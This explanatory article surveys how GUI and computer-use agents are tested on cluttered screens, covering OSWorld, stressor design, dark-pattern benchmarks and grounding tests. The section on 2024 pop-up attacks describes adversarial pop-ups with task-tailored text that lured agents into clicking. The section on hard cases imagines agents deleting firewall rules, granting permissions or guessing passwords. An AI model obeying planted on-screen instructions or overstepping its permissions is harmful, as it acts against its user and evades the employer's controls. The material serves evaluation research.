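# Robustness of GUI agents to cluttered and realistic interfaces

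## What GUI agents see, and what a clean test leaves out

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface by reading the screen, then clicking, typing and scrolling. An agent that controls a whole computer is also called a computer-use agent. Most GUI agents run on multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, and developers now build GUI control into their general models. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash can operate desktops, browsers and phones for work such as software testing, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

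Researchers usually test GUI agents by giving them tasks on a specially prepared computer and counting how many they complete. Robustness is how well an agent still completes the same tasks when the screen is less orderly, such as when a notification appears, windows overlap or a button is in an unusual place.

### One step of an agent's work

Suppose a user has a document open in a word processor and asks an agent to save it. The agent works in a loop. The software around the model captures the screen and sends the image to the model, along with the instruction and some record of earlier steps. The model decides what to do, in this case click Save, and then works out where on the screen to click, a step researchers call grounding. If the Save button runs from 1,200 to 1,280 pixels across and from 40 to 70 pixels down, a click at (1240, 55) hits it and a click at (1240, 95) misses, even if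 clicking Save was the right decision. The software then performs the click, the word processor writes the file, and a new image starts the next turn. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps.

Now a colleague sends a message, and a chat window opens over the Save button. The task and the test of success, a saved file, are the same, but the agent's image of the screen no longer shows the button. A capable agent closes or moves the window, or presses Ctrl+S. The shortcut can fail, though, if the chat window has taken the keyboard focus and receives the keystrokes. A weaker agent clicks where the Save button should be, hits the chat window instead, and then has to recover from a screen it did not expect.

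Timing adds to the difficulty because a pop-up may open while the model is still working out its reply. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenGCUA*, an Alibaba project to build an open computer-use agent, that a coordinate can be out of date by the time the agent clicks. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw agents click on pop-ups even when the target button was fully visible.

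The chat window is an example of a stressor, a documented change to the interface or its behaviour that leaves the task and its success criterion the same.

### Screenshot, accessibility tree and DOM

The chat window's effect on an agent depends on the agent's observation, the input it receives at each step. Three kinds of observation are common, and many agents combine them.

A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. It shows only what is in front, so the covered Save button doesn't appear in it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an agent that needs a product page in a background tab can ask for an image of the whole desktop and get an unrelated login page instead.

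An accessibility tree is a structured text list of the elements on screen, made for screen readers and other assistive software. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the popular desktop benchmark *OSWorld*, gave their agents each element's type, name, text, position and size. They had to filter the list because the raw version ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. After filtering, about 6,000 tokens were enough for 90% of observations. When the chat window opens, the tree gains new entries but typically still lists the Save button at its old position, with no sign that another window covers it. An agent that clicks at that position hits the chat window. An agent that operates the element through the accessibility interface needs no coordinate and can press Save underneath, so the disturbance may not affect it. Applications differ in how fully they support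 the tree, which limits how far agents can rely on it.

The DOM (document object model) is the browser's internal tree of a web page's elements, and it exists only for web pages. If the word processor runs in a browser tab, the DOM contains the Save button but not a chat window that belongs to another program. It does include a pop-up that is part of the page, such as a cookie banner, but lists its elements alongside the button it covers, so the agent has to work out from positions and stacking rules which one is in front. The DOM is good for exact checks. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clicked through seven sections of a website within a single program and, after each click, read from the DOM which section was active.

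Agents' scores have varied widely with the type of observation they receive, even on uncluttered screens. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that adding the accessibility tree to screenshots raised GPT-4V's task completion rate from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered that of Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 5.80% to 3.48%. A report that an agent "withstood pop-ups" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states which inputs the agent received.

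### Success rates and drops

The success rate is the share of task runs that end in the required state. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and it can be much higher than the success rate on the same runs. If an agent attempts ten tasks three times each and solves five every time, three once and two never, it succeeds in 18 of 30 runs. Its success rate is 60%, but its pass@3 is 80%. With one attempt per task the two figures are equal, which is why many published success rates are labelled pass@1.

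Testers measure robustness by running the same tasks without a stressor (the clean condition) and with it (the stressed condition). The absolute drop is the clean score minus the stressed score, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean score. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. An agent that falls from 40% to 25% has a smaller absolute drop (15 points) but a larger relative drop (37.5%), so the two measures can rank agents in opposite orders.

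### Where a disturbance enters

Xie and colleagues describe a computer task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. Its parts are easy to put in words:

- The state is everything that is true of the computer at a given moment, including open windows, file contents and network connections.
- The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent.
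- An action is a click, a keystroke, a scroll or the like. Agents in OSWorld write theirs as short Python commands, and can also choose to wait, to declare the task done or to declare it impossible.
- The transition is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action.

After the last step, a reward between 0 and 1 records how far the final state meets the goal.

In this picture, the next state follows from the current state and the agent's own action. The state can include a colleague who sends messages, but a test setup normally doesn't include one.

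A stressor can change the observation, the transition or the starting state. A video player that draws subtitles across the desktop changes the observation but leaves the document and its buttons as they were. If someone minimises the word processor just before the agent clicks to save a file, the transition changes, and the click lands on the desktop instead. A stressor that changes the starting state might leave the machine without a network connection, or waiting for a password, before the agent takes its first step. Sun and colleagues classify nine everyday disturbances this way.

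The chat window changes both the image and what a click at the old position does, so it does not fit neatly into one class. An agent may fail because it never noticed the covered button or because it could not recover after a wrong click, and these failures need different fixes.

### How OSWorld prepares the machine

OSWorld contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. 268 tasks involve one application and 101 involve several. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to set up, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page allows testers to leave them out. Many published scores therefore cover 361 tasks.

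For each task, the test software reads a configuration file, starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a saved snapshot, downloads the files the task needs, opens the right programs and sets the window sizes. Then the agent receives its instruction. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, a presentation is already open and the user asks the agent to duplicate the last two slides. When the agent stops, a script checks only the final state, such as the saved file or the browser's cookies, regardless of the steps the agent took.

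A condition is clean when the task's author arranged the windows on the screen and nobody else touches the machine while the agent works. The desktop need not be empty; Xie and colleagues, for example, deliberately began many tasks in the middle of someone's work, because that is when people ask for help.

Keeping a test environment clean takes effort. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes about 300 reported problems with the benchmark and how its maintainers repaired them. One task needed the cursor on the ninth line of a document, and the set-up pressed the down key eight times to get there, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. Other problems came from websites that had changed their layout or required visitors to prove they were human. The maintainers made set-up steps wait for one another, rewrote checks and replaced some websites. These repairs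 were right for a benchmark, since scores are hard to compare when the starting state fails at random. But people also encounter slow programs and human-verification pages in ordinary computer use, so each repair of this kind makes the test a little less realistic.

### Scores since 2024

The best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in April 2024, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.36%. By July 2025 the top result was 60.76%, from CoACT-1, a framework that could run code as well as click.

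The table tracks single models that worked from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. The first row is from Xie and colleagues, and the rest are from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' official results.

| Date | Best screenshot-only model | Step limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | 15 | 5.8% |
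| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

The figure of about 83% that circulated in mid-2026 comes from two Anthropic models that each scored 83.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 in the spring and Claude Opus 5 in August. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that also runs code, has the highest official score for any system, 90.2%, which it reached in July 2026. In October, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max led the table on Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, with 86.1%. Attention has since begun to move to OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark whose 108 tasks take a skilled human a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI.

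Small differences between these scores deserve little weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official run and 78.5% when Anthropic used its own revised test software. The tasks were also overhauled in 2025, and Epoch AI counted later edits to about 10% of the instructions. It judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors.

Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the benchmark's tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A chat window on the screen will hardly affect an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script. The agent's score may therefore hold up well under clutter even if it reads cluttered screens poorly.

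Scoring only the final state also hides mistakes made along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scored progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld but 75.7% on this measure.

### The ordinary screen

Zhou and colleagues explain that an agent on a user's own computer lacks most of the advantages of a prepared test machine. The user may be typing at the same time. Windows open and move for reasons unrelated to the task, old files with similar names sit next to the right one, and some accounts are logged out. An agent that scores 83% or 86% on the prepared machine may score lower under these conditions.

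In an early test, Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did relatively well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and began each one with the window moved, with the window shrunk to its minimum size, or with irrelevant programs maximised to clutter the screen. The agent saw screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around the elements. Performance dropped by 60 to 80%. These must be relative drops, since the original score was only 50.79%, so the agent's success rate under these conditions was roughly 10 to 20%. It could sometimes switch between windows but failed to maximise the one it needed.

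The sample is small, and it consists of tasks on which the agent had already done well. Scores on such tasks tend to fall on a rerun even without the stressors, so the stressors may not account for the whole drop. GPT-4V also completed only 11.77% of the full benchmark with the same kind of input. The result shows that simple changes to the windows could badly disrupt a weak agent in 2024, but it gives little basis for predicting how much a model that scores 86% would lose.

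## Choosing which interface conditions to test

A screen can be disorderly in far more ways than one test can cover, so a tester has to choose which conditions to include. The best way to start is to list the conditions the agent will meet where it will work. An agent that books travel in a browser will meet cookie banners and slow pages every day. One that edits spreadsheets on an office computer will meet chat windows, update notices and a user who moves things around. This list often contains many kinds of pop-up and little else, and grouping the entries shows what is missing.

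### Two ways of sorting stressors

One way to choose conditions is to group them by whether they affect the observation, the transition or the starting state, as Sun and colleagues do. They class five of their nine disturbances as changes to the observation: pop-ups, a lower resolution, small marks scattered over the screen, subtitles and the window of an extra program. Stray clicks and minimised windows affect the transition, and a lost connection and a locked screen affect the starting state.

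Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, a benchmark for websites and phones, sort disturbances by the mechanism that causes the difficulty:

- Visual noise changes what the agent sees, such as the colours, size or position of elements.
- Temporal noise changes when information arrives, through delays and interruptions.
- Behavioural noise changes how the interface responds to the agent's actions.
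- Logical noise changes what the content appears to mean, through misleading, ambiguous or contradictory wording.

Sorting stressors by what they touch helps test builders, because it shows where to insert the disturbance and what to reset afterwards. Sorting them by mechanism is more useful for interpreting the results. If an agent copes with restyled pages but fails on slow ones, its developers should work on how it waits and checks rather than on its vision.

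The table places ten conditions in both schemes. Some placements come from the two papers' own lists, and the others apply their definitions.

| Condition | What it touches | Mechanism | Where it fits two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner on a web page | Observation | Visual | Also behavioural if the page ignores clicks until the visitor answers |
| Dark mode | Observation | Visual | Also starting state if the tester switches on the real setting |
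| Unrelated program overlapping the task window | Observation | Visual | Also starting state, since a real program is running |
| Window moved mid-task | Transition | Temporal | Also visual, since the target is in a new place |
| Incoming call on a phone | Transition | Temporal | Also observation and visual, since the call covers the app |
| Page that loads slowly | Transition | Temporal | Also visual if the half-loaded page looks finished |
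| Lost network connection | Starting state | Temporal | Transition instead if the connection drops mid-task |
| Menu that opens only when the pointer rests on it | Transition | Behavioural | Also visual, since its entries are hidden at first |
| Page text in a regional dialect | Observation | Logical | Little overlap |
| Locked screen at the start | Starting state | Behavioural | Also visual, since the lock screen hides everything else |

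Many of the overlaps depend on how the tester builds the stressor. Sun and colleagues draw their pop-ups, marks and subtitles onto the screenshot before the agent receives it, without changing anything on the machine. A click on such a pop-up lands on whatever lies underneath, whereas a real chat window receives the click and can be closed, so the two test different things even though they may look identical in a screenshot. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree would not encounter the drawn pop-up. Testers should therefore record when each stressor starts, how long it lasts, what it changes on the machine and which kinds of observation reveal it.

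### Balancing the set

An average score over many stressors depends heavily on which ones are included. Of the seven phone disturbances in RealGUINoise, four are visual, two temporal, one behavioural and none logical. An agent that reads restyled screens well could get a good average even if it failed whenever a phone call interrupted it. Reporting a separate score for each category avoids this problem.

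The same caution applies to OSWorld-Noisy, a version of the OSWorld benchmark with interruptions. Its 153 small scripts come from *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training GUI agents by a different group from the *OpenGCUA* team. In 45 of the scripts, a simulated person works in another program, for example by taking notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar interruptions. Only nine interfere with the agent's own window or connection, for example by moving, shrinking or partly covering the window. Changes like those in Xie and colleagues' early test of GPT-4V therefore make up at most 6% of the scripts.

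It also helps to begin with one stressor at a time, since the cause of a failure under three at once is hard to trace. When Zhou and colleagues evaluate an agent, they interrupt each task exactly once, at a fixed moment, and use the same interruption for every model, so that no model scores better because its interruptions were easier.

### Ordinary, manipulative and hostile conditions

A pop-up may be an update notice, an offer with a barely visible "no thanks" link, or a fake that a criminal has planted. All three can cover the same part of the screen, but they test different abilities.

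In an ordinary disturbance, nobody is trying to mislead the user or the agent. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into choices they did not intend. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, require it to be manipulative, intentional and part of the site's own interface. This definition excludes clumsy design, which lacks the intent; ordinary advertising, where law and convention restrict deception; and phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), which comes from outside the site's design. An attack here means content that someone plants to make the agent act against its user.

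A cookie banner with equally visible buttons for accepting and refusing is an ordinary disturbance, but it becomes a dark pattern if the designer removes the refusal button to collect more consent. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this change raised consent rates by more than 20 percentage points.

Published labels do not always match these distinctions. Wu and colleagues describe their noise as non-adversarial, but it includes a fake search bar and invisible frames that intercept clicks. Some of their disturbances send the agent to a page with a message that it has been hijacked. Sun and colleagues present their pop-up as an everyday disturbance, but it reuses the design of a 2024 attack, including instructions on where to click. A chat notification has no such instructions, so an agent's score on that pop-up may partly reflect how readily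 it obeys on-screen instructions.

### The 2024 pop-up attacks

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested five leading models of the time on 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. A pop-up with text tailored to the user's request appeared at every step where the screen had room. The agents clicked on it in 86% of those steps.

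Average task success fell from 34.7% to 18.5%, a drop of about 16 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 47% relative drop. Simple warnings helped little. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-up as an advertisement, lowered the average click rate by no more than 25% in relative terms.

These models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents would respond. The experiment still shows why an attack success rate doesn't measure robustness to ordinary clutter. The 86% attack success rate is the share of steps in which the agent takes the bait, whereas robustness concerns the tasks it fails to complete. An agent can take the bait and still complete its task, or ignore the bait and fail anyway.

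On VisualWebArena, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 73% of steps, but their success rate fell only from 53.3% to 45.8%. The test software ignored these clicks, so each one used up only a single step, and more than half of the tasks could be finished within five steps. Clicking on a real pop-up might install malware, in which case the drop in success rate would understate the harm.

In one OSWorld experiment, GPT-4 Turbo, working from screenshots, completed 18% of the tasks without any attack. When shown the standard pop-up, it clicked on it 93.3% of the time and completed 2% of the tasks. With a variant that directed it to random points on the screen, it clicked on the pop-up only 11.8% of the time but still completed only 2%. The attack success rate did not include clicks elsewhere on the screen, although they could still ruin a task.

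The click rate also depends heavily on the attacker's skill with wording. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the tailored headline with a generic alarm, GPT-4o's click rate on VisualWebArena fell from 62.1% to 1.1%.

Testers who care about both ordinary clutter and hostile content need a separate test for each, with separate results. Ordinary clutter interferes with an agent by covering a button, taking the keyboard focus or delaying a page. It has no headline tailored to the task, and much of it contains no request. An agent that never clicks on a hostile pop-up might still fail when a harmless window hides the Save button, and an agent that easily moves the window aside may still obey a planted instruction.

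### Tests with dark patterns

DECEPTICON contains 700 web tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task pairs a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, with a dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. On the generated sites, the pattern had its intended effect in 60 to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. On the copies of real sites, the figures were 55 to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

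When Cuvin and colleagues removed the patterns from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. With the patterns, the agents completed 20 to 37%, and people completed 81%.

The task-generation method could in principle tune the patterns against agents, because an agent tries each task and its results can guide a harder version in the next round. Cuvin and colleagues ran only one round to avoid this. The gap between agents and people is also large on the copies of real sites, which did not go through this process.

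SusBench gives a more favourable picture of agents. Its 313 tasks run on 55 live consumer websites, where a browser extension inserts nine types of dark pattern. Guo and colleagues tested five agents and 29 people, most of whom did not notice the additions. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but they avoided several other types, including fake social proof such as invented reviews, more than 85% of the time.

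In DECEPTICON, by contrast, social proof worked on agents in 60 to 94% of attempts and on people in 18%. The two benchmarks use different websites and build their patterns differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Whatever the reason, a tester can infer little from a category's name about how hard a particular example will be.

Dark patterns also need a separate measure, because an agent can finish the task and still fall for one. Cuvin and colleagues count a purchase as successful even if the order includes unwanted extras, and record separately whether the pattern worked. People succeeded in 81% of attempts on the generated sites and fell for the pattern in 31%, so they did both in at least 12%.

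### Rules for a fair stressor

A drop in the success rate is evidence of weak robustness only if the agent could have succeeded under the stressor. Four rules follow from this:

- The task stays solvable with the information and permissions the agent has.
- The goal stays the same, and the success check still works.
- The agent can recover from the disturbance and has enough steps left to finish.
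- People can still do the task.

OSWorld-Noisy is a good worked case because Zhou and colleagues turned most of this into three constraints on their scripts.

First, a script may send clicks and keystrokes only to windows that it has opened and brought to the front itself. Otherwise, a simulated colleague who is meant to be typing notes could type into the spreadsheet the agent is editing, and the agent could do everything right and still hand in a damaged file. It is still fair to fail the agent if it doesn't notice that the notes are now in front and types into them.

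Second, a script must not touch any file or folder that the success check uses. The colleague can save the notes, but not over the spreadsheet.

Third, the agent must be able to recover within a few standard actions. If a simulated colleague's window is in the way, the agent is expected to return to the right program. If a dialog is in the way, the agent is expected to dismiss it, press Escape or wait. If the agent's own window has moved or shrunk, the agent can drag it back or resize it.

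The timing of a disturbance also matters, because one that takes three actions to undo is unfair when only two remain. Zhou and colleagues leave enough steps after each interruption for the agent to recover and finish. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues introduced a stray click or minimised the windows at step 12 of 15, so an agent that still had several steps of work to do could fail simply because it ran out of steps.

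The constraints do not show that people can complete the tasks, so people need to try them. Wu and colleagues asked people to carry out a sample of their disturbed tasks, and they finished all of them within the ten steps that agents were allowed. The sample covered every category of noise, but not every task. One disturbance is a failed page whose retry button keeps leading back to the same error, and a tester should check by hand that a task with such a page can still be finished. Cuvin and colleagues had people check their generated tasks and discarded almost 70% of them because the dark pattern did not work properly, the task could not be solved, or it repeated another one.

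Two simple trial runs with the stressor in place catch many of the remaining errors. A known correct solution, adjusted for the stressor, should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. If the task is to switch on dark mode and the stressor is dark mode, the idle agent passes, which shows that this pairing of task and stressor is invalid.

### Hard cases

A login screen is a fair test only if the agent can get past it. Sun and colleagues lock the screen before the agent starts. Their instructions give the computer's password to general models such as GPT-4o, but not to UI-TARS, a family of models specialised for GUI work. The UI-TARS models therefore cannot get past the screen, so their drops in performance are not comparable with those of the general models.

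An agent that reaches a locked screen without the password should stop and report that the screen is locked. If the test checks only for a finished file, this agent scores zero, the same as one that guesses passwords until it runs out of steps. Such cases are better left out of the success rate and scored separately, by whether the agent reported the problem and stopped without doing harm. They can be included in the main test if the instruction gives the password or a simulated user supplies it on request.

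Sun and colleagues' proposed remedy also relies on reporting. Before work begins, a second model inspects the screen and reports a locked screen or missing connection so that it can be repaired. This is sensible, but an agent's success on the repaired machine does not show that it can work around the original problem.

A lost network connection barely matters to an agent that is editing a local file, but it makes a task on a live website impossible. A fair test restores the connection after a set time or leaves the agent a normal way to reconnect. Sun and colleagues cut the connection with firewall rules, but the password they give to general models also grants administrator rights, so a capable agent could delete the rules and the test would count this as a success. Many employers would not want an agent to disable a firewall to finish a task, so the tester should decide beforehand which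 repairs are allowed.

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, satisfies the rule that people can still do the task, but websites use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out. Wu and colleagues included one among their disturbances, whereas Guo and colleagues removed sites whose CAPTCHAs blocked agents. If a test includes a CAPTCHA, it should count as an acceptable result when the agent hands the puzzle to the user.

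AgentHijack simulates a stray click by pressing a random button on the screen, possibly in the program the agent is using. Real users make stray clicks too, but this version would break the first constraint of OSWorld-Noisy. The click might open a menu, which is easy to close, or delete a paragraph, which may be hard to recover if the agent did not see the deletion. Limiting the stray click to buttons whose effects can be undone in one action keeps the disturbance realistic and fair.

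OSWorld-Noisy's interruptions include permission requests, which the agent is supposed to dismiss. An agent that clicks "Allow" instead may still produce the right file and pass the success check. To catch this, the tester has to compare the machine's permissions before and after the run.

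## Testing whether an agent finds its target on a crowded screen

The simplest way to test an agent on a crowded screen is to give it one static screenshot and one instruction, such as "click the Paste button", and record where it would click. The test's builders have already drawn a box around the correct element, and a click inside the box counts as a hit. Click accuracy is the share of test items that the agent hits.

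A static test of this kind measures little besides grounding, because the agent cannot run out of steps or lose keyboard focus, and every model receives the same pixels. A tester can therefore separate clutter from occlusion, which usually occur together. Clutter is the amount of irrelevant material on the screen, while occlusion means that another window or element covers part or all of the target. A desktop with twelve open windows is cluttered even if the Save button is in plain view, but two windows are enough for occlusion if one covers the button.

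### How WinDeskGround builds a desktop

In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) control clutter and occlusion separately by assembling desktops from parts. They started with 585 screenshots of real Windows application windows from nine kinds of software, including browsers, office programs, games and developer tools. OmniParser, a screen-reading model, drew boxes around the elements in each screenshot. Its descriptions were often inaccurate, so a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote new ones for a selection of the elements. This produced 1,356 instruction-target pairs.

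Software then pastes several captures onto a 2560 × 1440 pixel desktop background. Because the software places each window, the target's position can be calculated, which avoids the difficulty of labelling real crowded desktops by hand. The tester sets the number of windows, how much of the target is visible, and how closely the other windows resemble the target window. Similar windows act as distractors, which are irrelevant content that may attract the agent's click. The software measures resemblance by comparing text descriptions of the elements, so it finds buttons with similar meanings rather than similar shapes.

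Zhao and colleagues combine these settings into five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Windows | Visible share of target | Similar-distractor setting | Their description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2–4 | 100% | 1 | Simple desktop |
| L2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 2 | Common usage |
| L3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 3 | Busy workflow |
| L4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 4 | Dense layout |
| L5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 5 | Chaotic |

Suppose the software has to build an L4 desktop with ten windows. With invented measurements, it would work like this:

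1. It draws a target from the collection, here the Paste button in a Word window. In the capture, the button runs from 200 to 300 pixels across and from 80 to 120 pixels down.
2. It places the window in an area that suits its category. Browsers go near the centre, for example, and chat programs towards the lower right. If the Word window's top left corner lands at (500, 250), the button now runs from 700 to 800 pixels across and from 330 to 370 down.
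3. It ranks the other windows by resemblance, so a file manager with its own Paste button comes near the top of the list.
4. It adds nine windows, starting from the top of the list, and tries new positions until the visible share of the target is within the range for L4. A file manager whose left edge is at 760 hides the right-hand 40 pixels of the button and leaves 60% in view.
5. It draws the finished desktop, counts the target's visible pixels as a check, and saves the image with the target's coordinates.

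The pixel count is necessary because the published algorithm compares each new window with the target separately, so two windows could each pass the check but together hide too much of the target. The algorithm also doesn't trim the target's box to its visible part, so a click at (780, 350) would count as a hit, even though on a real desktop it would land on the file manager. Testers who reuse the method should add this trimming step.

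At least 30% of the target is always visible. Zhao and colleagues chose this limit after an informal inspection in which people also became much less consistent at identifying targets covered more heavily than that.

### Clutter and occlusion measured separately

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models. In tests with a single window, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI each hit the target more than 80% of the time, OS-Atlas about 55% and SeeClick about 25%.

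Adding windows hardly reduced accuracy as long as the target stayed in view. With up to 12 windows on the desktop, UGround, UI-TARS and InfiGUI remained 70 to 80% accurate, and OS-Atlas stayed at around 50%. SeeClick remained below 20%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its low input resolution.

Occlusion was far more damaging. In an experiment with only two windows on the desktop, the three stronger models scored above 75% when the target was fully visible and below 20% when only 30 to 50% of it was visible.

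Distractors that resembled the target made almost no difference, but they sat in windows behind the target window, so an agent could do well by preferring whatever was in front. Zhao and colleagues chose this arrangement to separate the effect of resemblance from that of occlusion, and they acknowledge that it may understate the difficulty of real screens.

Look-alikes seem to matter more when they are side by side in the same window. *RankGround* (2026) describes a system in which a small model first picks the part of the screenshot that should contain the target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screens from professional software, this model picked the wrong part for 19.9% of icons and 5.5% of text targets. Its error rate reached 41.9% on 62 items from Origin, a program whose toolbars contain many chart icons of similar shape. Comparing text descriptions, as WinDeskGround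 does, might not capture this problem.

Results from *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also qualify the finding on clutter. The researchers kept a target screenshot at its original size and placed one or three unrelated screenshots beside it, in a two-cell or four-cell grid. Accuracy fell for most of the models they tested, although every target was still fully visible. The whole image grows in this test, so the agent has a larger area to search, whereas the desktop in WinDeskGround stays the same size however many windows it holds. The *ScaleDiag* setup is closer to working across several monitors. Larger models were not consistently better at ignoring the extra screenshots, and a model's skill with small targets did not reliably predict how well it handled them.

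### All the settings together

Accuracy fell steeply when Zhao and colleagues raised all three settings together. The table gives the best result at each level and their figures on the quality of the test items.

| Level | Best click accuracy | Accurate target boxes | Items with several valid targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 61.6% (InfiGUI) | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| L3 | 44.9% (InfiGUI) | 97.4% | 9.4% |
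| L4 | 21.4% (InfiGUI) | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| L5 | 10–11% (UI-TARS and InfiGUI) | 79.6% | 15.4% |

UGround fell to 7.1% at L5. The L2 result may matter most in practice, because Zhao and colleagues regard that level as common usage. At L2, with four to six windows and at least 80% of the target visible, the best model still missed almost two targets in five.

Clutter and similar distractors did little harm separately, but they are likely to do more when the target is partly hidden, because the hidden part may be what distinguishes it from similar elements in other windows. For example, if another window covers the second word of a "Save as" button, the agent sees only "Save" and could mistake a fully visible Save button in a different program for the target.

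The instructions also contribute to the problem, because Qwen wrote each one for an element in a single window. "Click the search box" may be clear in that window but fit several search boxes on a desktop with 12 windows. This would explain why the share of items with several valid targets rises from 4.6% at L1 to 15.4% at L5.

Zhao and colleagues use the term visibility bias for a model's tendency to choose a fully visible element over the correct one when the correct one is partly hidden. In their example, another window partly covers the Paste option in a menu. A person could still recognise the option from part of the word and half of the icon, but UGround clicks on a similar, uncovered icon elsewhere. The example is persuasive, but it is a single case from one model. Measuring the bias would require sorting all the misses by where they landed, because some may be near misses on a neighbouring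 control. In an example from *GroundAnything* (2026), the target was a small plot title on a desktop with several windows, and the comparison models' clicks drifted towards the controls around it.

A tester can't tell from the five levels how much each setting contributes, because all three change at once. Crossing the settings makes this measurable. For each target, the tester makes four desktops, one for each combination of two or twelve windows and a fully or 60% visible target, and keeps the target in the same place. Suppose that going from two windows to twelve lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% when the target is fully visible, and from 60% to 40% when it is partly hidden. The drop is 2 points in the first case and 20 in the second, and the 18-point difference is the interaction between the number of windows and the target's visibility.

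### Could flaws in the test explain the collapse?

At L5, about a fifth of the target boxes are inaccurate, 15.4% of items have more than one valid target, and 17% of targets are not clickable. These faults are serious because an agent can respond correctly to such an item and still be marked wrong.

The three groups of faulty items are too small to account for the whole decline. Even if they did not overlap and every item in them counted as a hit, the best models would reach only about 64% at L5, compared with more than 80% on a single window. But the faults make the exact L5 score unreliable, so results at L2 and L3, where more than 97% of the boxes are accurate, are a better basis for comparing models.

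Zhao and colleagues also do not state whether people or a model judged the items at each level. They describe a check in which three people reviewed 100 items and approved 99% of the boxes and 85% of the instructions. The figures for individual levels cannot come from that sample because they move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which would fit 500 items per level.

The lack of human scores for the five levels is a larger gap. If people also failed on most L5 desktops, the models' low scores there would reflect missing information rather than poor perception. The 30% limit makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

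The target's position could distort some comparisons too. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved the same icons across a grid of 1,600 positions and found that each model had blind zones, areas of the screen where its accuracy dropped sharply. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was also tested in WinDeskGround, scored below 80% in 63% of the positions. Moving real ScreenSpot-Pro targets into its weakest areas lowered its accuracy by 28.8 points.

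WinDeskGround places windows according to their category, so a model that seems bad at chat programs may instead be bad at finding targets in the lower right of the screen. This problem affects the occlusion result less, because the software places the target before covering it.

Some category results are based on very few targets. At L3, InfiGUI scored 28.57% on advanced tools such as PowerShell, while UGround and UI-TARS each scored 14.29%. These percentages would fit a sample of 21 targets, in which case InfiGUI found six and the other two models found three each.

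### Newer and larger models

All five models in WinDeskGround are open, and four have about seven billion parameters. Leading models now locate visible elements much more reliably than these. *MHVF* (2026) compares published ScreenSpot-Pro scores. Methods that use OS-Atlas-7B without a second model reach 31 to 50%, while GPT-5.5 reaches 87.9% with a method that zooms in on the target in stages.

Progress has also been fast on *PointerBench* (2026), which tests precise pointing. GPT-5 averages 23.0%, GPT-5.5 59.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7% and Claude Fable 5 83.2%. Claude Fable 5 scores 97.6% on the "Sheets" part but still only 69.6% on the "Text" part.

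A model that points well at some kinds of targets can do poorly on others. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 61.8% on PointerBench but scored 32.4% on 185 items from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning in GUI grounding. That was the highest score of any model tested there. People chose the right target 96.9% of the time, although they answered in a somewhat different format.

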